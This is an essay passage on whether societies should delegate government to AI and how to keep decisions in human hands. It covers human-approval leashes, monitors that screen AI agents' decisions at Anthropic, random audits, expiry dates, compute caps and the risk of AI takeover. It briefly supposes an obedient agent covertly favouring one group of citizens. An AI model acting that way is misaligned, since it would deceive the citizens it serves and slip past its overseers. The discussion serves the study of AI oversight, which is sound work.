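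Lottery winners are closer to people with secure wealth. A 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman found that 22 winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours, but a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Large prizes produced a lasting increase in life satisfaction and a smaller effect on day-to-day happiness. Another study of Swedish winners found that their yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, so most did not give up work. These studies are good evidence that unearned money does not ruin people, but winners keep the vote and can still do work that someone needs.

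### People who lose control

Langer and Rodin (1976) ran the best-known experiment on control in a Connecticut nursing home, comparing 91 residents on two floors. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives, and they chose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. He told residents on the other floor that the staff would take care of them. Nurses watered their plants, and staff chose their film night. After three weeks, 93% of the first group were rated as having improved, and 71% of the second as having got worse.

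Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. Textbooks often repeat this result, but Rodin and Langer had to publish a correction because they had overstated its statistical strength. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eleven. The researchers had also assigned whole floors to each group, rather than individuals, so any other difference between the floors could explain the result.

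Schulz (1976) tried something similar with 40 nursing-home residents and student visitors. Residents who could decide when the visits happened did better than those who got surprise visits. But residents who were only told the times in advance did just as well, so predictability may have mattered more than control. A follow-up by Schulz and Hanusa (1978) found that the groups that had benefited declined sharply after the visits ended, so giving people something to look forward to and then taking it away may have been worse than never giving it.

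Choosing a film night is a matter of personal autonomy, which the pampered aristocrats would still have. Swiss research is more relevant to self-government. Frey and Stutzer (2000) surveyed more than 6,000 residents and found that people were happier in cantons where citizens could more easily vote directly on laws. Foreigners, who lived under the same laws but could not vote on them, benefited much less. This suggests that taking part matters, as well as the results. But Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no robust effect of direct democracy on happiness after allowing for cultural differences between French-speaking and German-speaking cantons.

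Nobody has measured what happens when a whole people loses self-government and keeps everything else, but the closest evidence suggests that any effect on happiness may be small. Krook would not accept this answer, because he holds that people without freedom cannot be truly happy, whatever they feel. If so, no survey could settle the question. It seems clearer to say that such people might be happy and still lack something worth having.

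### What poverty, illness and work already take away

Most people today have much less control over their lives than the pampered aristocrats would have. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that about 808 million people lived on less than $3 a day. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. Serious illness can restrict where people live and what they do, and can shorten their lives.

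Ordinary jobs also take away autonomy. Dana's managers at her old warehouse job might have told her when to arrive, how fast to walk and when to go to the toilet. A study of more than 10,000 British civil servants found that those with little control over their work had nearly twice the odds of developing heart disease. Later research that pooled many studies found a smaller increase in risk, about 23%, for people whose jobs combined heavy demands with little control. But Collier cites surveys in which about 85% of Americans are at least somewhat satisfied with their jobs.

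Many people also have little self-government to lose. According to V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that measures democracy, 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. A farmer living in extreme poverty under a dictator would gain food, medicine and free time from a benevolent machine government. She would lose only the hope of one day having a say in government, so it would be hard to tell her that the exchange was a bad one.

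For Dana, the balance is less clear. She would gain about 40 hours a week, but she, her fellow citizens and their grandchildren would lose the power to remove their government.

It isn't obvious that people must give up self-government to live in comfort. Machines could grow the food and treat the sick while people went on making their own laws. Ancient Athens is a partial and grim precedent, because many of its citizens had time for politics partly because of slave labour. The city also paid poorer citizens to sit on juries and, later, to attend the assembly. If machines did the work that slaves did in Athens, everyone could have the time to govern that only some Athenians had.

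## Ways to keep decisions in human hands, and what they cost

Free time is of little use for self-government if machines have already made the decisions. People could slow the machines down, limit what they delegate to them, or make sure that any power they delegate can be taken back. With each of these measures, people give up something the machines could have done for them, and the measure can fail even if the machines are aligned.

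### Approval with a quiz

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a "leash" for AI in a 2023 talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He assumed that powerful AI systems would basically do what people intend, but expected that competition would still lead people to hand them more and more decisions. Under his proposal, an AI must ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a very large payment or firing someone. The AI enforces this limit itself, so he admitted that "leash" is slightly the wrong word.

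To approve an action, the person would have to understand the reasons for it and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the AI might have to teach her the background and then quiz her. If the AI at the kitchen-equipment wholesaler proposed closing a warehouse, for example, the manager might have to explain what would happen to deliveries if fuel prices doubled. This would make it harder to approve decisions out of habit, as many human overseers do.

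Schulman thought developers could start on this immediately. An assistant that asks its user before spending money or giving a password to another website already protects that user from fraud, and building one would be good practice.

He also called the idea deeply flawed. Firms would want to drop the leash because it slows them down. He was more worried about overregulation, because once regulators are involved, workers in every occupation have a reason to lobby for rules that keep AI from doing their jobs. He gave the example of New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because their union lobbied for them. Keeping conductors gives the public no extra control, and similar rules across occupations would forfeit many of the benefits of AI.

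The machine writes both the lesson and the quiz, so a manager can understand everything she was told about the warehouse and still not know that a better plan exists. A poor definition of "consequential" can also let serious mistakes through. Robodebt claimed an average of about A$3,900 per person, so requiring approval only for debts above A$10,000 would have missed most of a A$1.7 billion mistake.

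Some plans may also be too hard for anyone to understand. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano, an AI safety researcher, imagines an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it, as Schulman's rule would require, and permanently give up many things that AI could do for them.

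### How many decisions people could approve

A figure that Anthropic published in September 2026 gives some idea of how much work approval would involve. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Assume that each agent makes one decision a day that needs approval, and that a person needs 15 minutes to understand it. Neither assumption comes from Anthropic. Approval would then take

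30,000 × 0.25 hours = 7,500 hours

or about 940 eight-hour working days, every day. If the agents referred only one of these decisions in a hundred, approval would take 75 hours a day, which nine or ten people could manage.

Whether that is affordable depends on what counts as a decision. In August, Anthropic's monitoring software screened more than a billion agent decisions before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Most of the decisions it screened were presumably steps too small for anyone to want to approve individually. The table is still based on an assumed 15 minutes per decision.

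| What people review | Decisions a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One decision per agent | 30,000 | 940 |
| One in a hundred of those | 300 | 9 or 10 |
| Every decision the software screens | 32 million | 1 million |
| One in a hundred of those | 320,000 | 10,000 |
| Only decisions the software blocks | 690 | 21 |

Anthropic's staff review only a small share of the agents' work themselves. A separate monitor checks the work afterwards, and Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that it flags one or two cases per thousand. According to Mint, about 100,000 transcripts a week go to further automated review and about 50 reach a person. At 15 minutes each, one person could review those 50 in less than two working days.

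Machines choose nearly everything that people look at. This may be sensible for security, the system's purpose, but it would be a poor way to keep people in charge of a government, because an obedient agent might favour one group of citizens over another without doing anything that looked like misbehaviour.

People could check some decisions at random instead of relying on the machine's choice. If they check 1% of decisions and the machine makes the same mistake n times, the chance that they miss every instance is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 instances and 5% for 300. Reviewers checking at random would therefore have found Robodebt's income averaging almost immediately, provided they recognised it as an error. Random checks are almost useless for a decision that a government makes only once, such as going to war.

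Requiring human approval for even a small share of decisions can hold up everything else. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Ends for people, means for machines

Choosing the ends and leaving the means to machines would take people much less time. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes a version of this. He would let the most accurate machine answer factual questions, such as whether a tumour is cancerous. He would keep judgments for people, especially where values or rights conflict, as when one neighbour wants to play music and another wants quiet. Once people had worked out the rules, machines might apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

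This would leave people with the choices that seem to matter most, but choosing the means often settles a conflict of values too. Suppose the Seattle council tells its budget system to spend $10 million on preventing as many deaths from fire as possible. Spending it all on a few districts with old apartment blocks would save ten lives, and spreading it across the city would save seven. The system chooses the old apartment blocks, and the outer districts keep their slow fire engines. Some residents would think this unfair and others would think the three extra lives matter more, but the council has settled the question without knowing it came up.

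The council could add another aim, such as a maximum wait of eight minutes anywhere in the city. But its members would probably think of this only after they had seen the plan, so they can't choose the aims once and then leave the planning to the machine.

An immigration rule, Schneier's own example of a judgment, has the same problem. A parliament might decide to admit 50,000 workers a year to fill shortages and let a machine design the points system. Points for salary would put engineers ahead of care workers, and points for language would give people from some countries an advantage over people from others. Both are ways to fill vacancies, but members of any parliament would argue about them if they noticed them. Sending hard cases back to people doesn't help much, because a care worker with too few points is an easy case under the rule.

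A commenter on Schneier's essay replied that if a society decided how to combine its members' values, there would probably be an objectively best policy, and AI could find it more easily than people. That may be true, but most of the political argument would then be about how to combine those values.

A better design would have the machine offer several plans and list who gains and loses under each. A law with 20 yes-or-no choices has 2^20 possible versions, more than a million, so members of parliament still couldn't consider them all, and the machine would largely determine which few they saw. The opposition would need the right to ask for versions of its own and enough time to think of them.

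### Reserved decisions and expiry dates

However good AI became, a constitution could reserve some decisions for people, such as declaring war, passing criminal laws, amending the constitution and switching the AI off. Most participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey wanted to keep laws and criminal sentences away from AI even if it was more accurate.

Reserving a decision for humans means accepting a worse or slower one. But slowness does less harm when the law imposes it on everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's observation that even an AI that kept improving itself could not hold elections sooner than a constitution allows. A parliament could require 30 days of debate before voting on any law drafted by AI.

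The list protects very little if machines do everything that leads up to the decision. A president may have the sole right to declare war, but machines may have positioned the fleet, interpreted the satellite pictures and written the three options on her desk. To keep real control, she would need people who could interpret the pictures and write a fourth option without the machines.

People can set expiry dates on the powers they delegate. If Seattle's ordinance on autonomous budgeting has no end date, the machine stays in charge until the council votes to repeal it. If the ordinance expires after four years, the machine's supporters must win a vote to keep it, so a council that can't agree takes the budget back.

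Legislatures do not always use expiry dates to reconsider the powers they have granted. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, which finally lapsed in 2020. An expiry date is an even weaker check when nobody else can do the work. A city with no budget staff will renew the AI's authority every time.

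### Staff who can take over

An expiry date therefore needs a group of people who could replace the machine. In some fields they would be cheap. If Seattle kept 20 budget staff at $200,000 each, it would pay $4 million a year, less than 0.1% of its annual budget. The staff could practise by writing one department's budget without the machine each year, and the council could adopt it. That department might get a worse budget, but a rehearsal with no consequences would teach the staff less and would not show whether they could cope.

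In other fields, keeping enough people to replace the AI fully would be far too expensive. Dana's benefits agency could not afford thousands of spare caseworkers to take over the weekly adjustments, but it could keep its original 100 if the law let it return to annual reviews in an emergency. Claimants would get a cruder service for a while, but people could run it.

Organisations sometimes pay for skills they hope not to need. The US Navy stopped training officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s and later brought the training back, partly because it feared an enemy could disable GPS. A budget office has no enemy to remind the council of the danger, and in a year with a shortfall the council will see 20 people doing work that a machine does better. It may also struggle to hire good people for a career spent mostly on rehearsals.

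### An AI representative for every citizen

To stop superhuman advice from helping only those who already have power, a government could give every citizen an AI representative that reads proposed laws, explains how they would affect her, and argues for her in public consultations. Dana's representative might have noticed the rule about ten job applications a week, on page 212 of the regulations, before the minister signed them.

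Good AI advisers could also make it harder for officials to hide failure. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman imagines an AI adviser that examines a government's effort to get a vaccine quickly and points out which regulation to cancel and which person to replace. Nobody has yet measured whether governments would listen to such advice.

David Duvenaud expects politicians to rely on AI so much that they become "passthroughs" for it. He told Wiblin this might be good in the short run, because AI advisers could make parties work better and voters feel better represented.

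AI representatives would need to serve the citizen even if someone else paid for them, and to be about as capable as the ministry's AI. They would also need to differ from one another, because a bias they all share does not cancel out, however many residents take part. Suppose 52% of Seattle's residents oppose a new stadium, but every representative runs on the same model, which mistakes 5% of opponents for supporters. The reported opposition falls to 0.95 × 52%, or 49.4%, and the city builds the stadium. The errors would largely cancel if the model misread as many supporters as opponents.

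A representative that always guessed correctly could still weaken self-government. Dana would influence the law without thinking about it, which is close to the passivity that Mill feared. The city could ask her to confirm her representative's position on the few issues she cared about most, though she might soon approve those out of habit.

### Limits on AI development

People could avoid many of these problems by not building the AI systems that cause them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent anyone from developing AI that combines high autonomy, broad ability and superhuman intelligence. He would allow powerful "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties and remains under human control.

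Governments would measure the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, then set hard caps on both. The cap on running AI would limit the systems' speed as well as their capability, which would narrow the gap between AI and human speed that makes human approval awkward. Aguirre thinks the caps are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and the chips could contain security features that help.

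Under the caps, people would lose, or at least wait longer for, whatever only the banned systems could do. Aguirre thinks tools could provide most of the benefits people want, including better medicine and faster science, but this is a forecast. A fixed cap would also become looser as programmers learned to do more with the same computing power. If efficiency doubled every year, for example, then after five years the cap would allow systems that would have needed 32 times as much computing power at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, against growing opposition from the firms affected.

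The caps would not necessarily stop a handover either. Seattle's system is superhuman only at budgets, so it could fall within the rules for tools. A country could hand its budgets, benefits and courts to separate tools and end up with little real control, even if none of them had general intelligence. Limits on development would give people more time, but they would still need rules about what to delegate.

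### Why going first is costly

A firm or country that adopts any of these safeguards alone may lose ground to those that don't, as supervised firms do in the market-share model. In this example, two rival countries both care about human control. Each number is an invented score that combines wealth, security and self-government for the country choosing.

| | Rival keeps human approval | Rival drops it |
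|---|---|---|
| **Keep human approval** | 8 | 3 |
| **Drop it** | 11 | 6 |

A country scores three points more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore drop it and score 6 each, although they would have scored 8 each if both had kept it. An agreement that penalized dropping approval by four points would solve the problem. A country would then score 8 by keeping approval and 7 by dropping it if its rival kept it, or 3 and 2 if its rival dropped it.

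Duvenaud doubts that voters could force their governments to keep humans in charge if other countries did not. In his interview with Wiblin, he predicts that politicians will promise to keep humans in the loop, find that doing so puts the country at too great a disadvantage, and drop the policy. Voters will then choose someone who promises it more firmly, with the same result. His prediction seems too confident for decisions little affected by foreign competition, such as criminal sentencing, but it is plausible for armies and export industries.

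AI developers were in a similar position in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, quotes him as saying that his plan would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead in AI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that other executives disagreed about how to slow down and that President Trump rejected new rules. In November, the evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei may have been sincere, since he could want the whole industry to slow down without wanting Anthropic to do so alone.

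An agreement needs a way to detect violations, and human approval leaves traces that inspectors could check. If people need 15 minutes per decision, a staff of 50 can approve at most 200 decisions an hour, so a company with that staff and 5,000 approved decisions an hour is breaking the agreement. Secret military systems would be harder to inspect, and they are the systems on which rivals would most fear falling behind.

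Liability could also change what firms gain by going first. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of the most dangerous AI systems, which would make them pay for harm even if they were careful, and a safe harbour from it for more limited and controllable systems. A government could extend the idea to firms that use AI, so that autonomous firms always pay for harm, while firms with human approval pay only when the victim can prove carelessness. If each accident does $20 million of damage and victims can prove carelessness in one case out of four, an autonomous firm pays $20 million per accident and a supervised firm pays $5 million on average. The supervised firm then has a reason to keep its approvers even if they prevent no accidents. The victims bear the cost, because three out of four get nothing when a supervised firm injures them.

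Trade rules could protect a country's home market. The European Union already charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the carbon emitted in making them, so that foreign producers gain less from weaker climate rules. If human approval added 5% to the price of a product, a country could charge 5% on imports from firms that had dropped that step. The country's exporters would still be at a disadvantage abroad, and customs officers can't tell by inspecting a product whether a human decided to make it. The charge would work best if several large economies adopted it together.

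### Lives and money

Waiting for human approval can kill people. Suppose an AI system finds a safe way to release a vaccine sooner, and officials take five days to understand and approve it. If the vaccine would have saved 2,000 people a day, 10,000 people die because of the delay.

Sometimes people can make the decision in advance. Before any epidemic, a parliament could decide how much risk it would accept from a new vaccine, and let a machine release one as soon as trials met that standard. People would still make the judgment about risk, and nobody would die waiting for officials to approve the vaccine. This works only for emergencies that someone has foreseen, and unless people kept the skill to check whether the standard had been met, a machine would have to decide that too.

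The cost in wealth can also be large. An economy that grows by 4% a year is 3.2 times as big after 30 years, while one that grows by 3% is only 2.4 times as big. If human control caused the difference, people would end up about a quarter poorer than they could have been. A rich country might accept that loss, but in a poor country it would mean fewer clinics and less clean water.

These drawbacks vary so much that one rule for every decision makes little sense. Choosing a statue is almost entirely a question of values, and a month's delay harms nobody. When a dose of medicine is dangerous, hardly anyone disagrees about the aim, and waiting a month to correct it could be fatal. A society that wanted to govern itself while limiting these drawbacks would keep the decisions where people disagree about what matters and delay does little harm. Defence is the hardest case, because people disagree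 deeply about when to use force and a slow decision may lose the war.

Permanent human control might also be unfair to the machines. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that people will eventually build AI systems that it would be seriously wrong to mistreat. He thinks companies should not build large numbers of such systems and use them as tools to make money.

### Handing over later, or not at all

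Paul Christiano thinks people should not rush a handover to AI, though he does not rule one out. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would satisfy him that people were ready to hand control to AI. Christiano answered that even in a hundred years he would probably be unhappy with an arrangement that threw humans away and started afresh with machines.

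He argues that building AI is a technical process that takes only years, while choosing what should succeed humanity is a collective decision that people would naturally spread over generations. He wants to separate the two, so that people could build AI they were happy to let run a company or fight a war on their behalf without also deciding who should inherit the world. He says that if they can't build AI without making that decision, they shouldn't build it.

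In the meantime, people would raise children, argue, live with the new technology and try to make slightly better decisions with each generation. Christiano understands this process and trusts it more than a single jump to a very different world. He also says no company should make the choice. When Patel pointed out that Christiano would help choose most of Anthropic's board, Christiano replied that he would be unhappy if Anthropic simply decided it was time to hand over the future. He thinks people are not collectively ready, partly because most of them are not yet involved in the decision.

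Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that people may one day choose to build AI systems that are less like tools and more like wise benefactors, but thinks humanity as a whole should decide this deliberately, after learning how to do it safely. He would cap AI development first. In Christiano's typical picture of the future, AI systems run companies and fight wars for people, who spend less and less of their own time on either. He calls this the most desirable world he thinks is achievable, though not the best imaginable.

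In Christiano's picture, people delegate almost everything to machines well before they decide whether to make the delegation permanent. After a century in which machines ran the companies and fought the wars, people might have none of the staff, skills or independent advice they would need to do anything else. They could still hold the debate Christiano wants, but they could not in practice refuse the handover unless they had borne the expense of keeping that ability all along.
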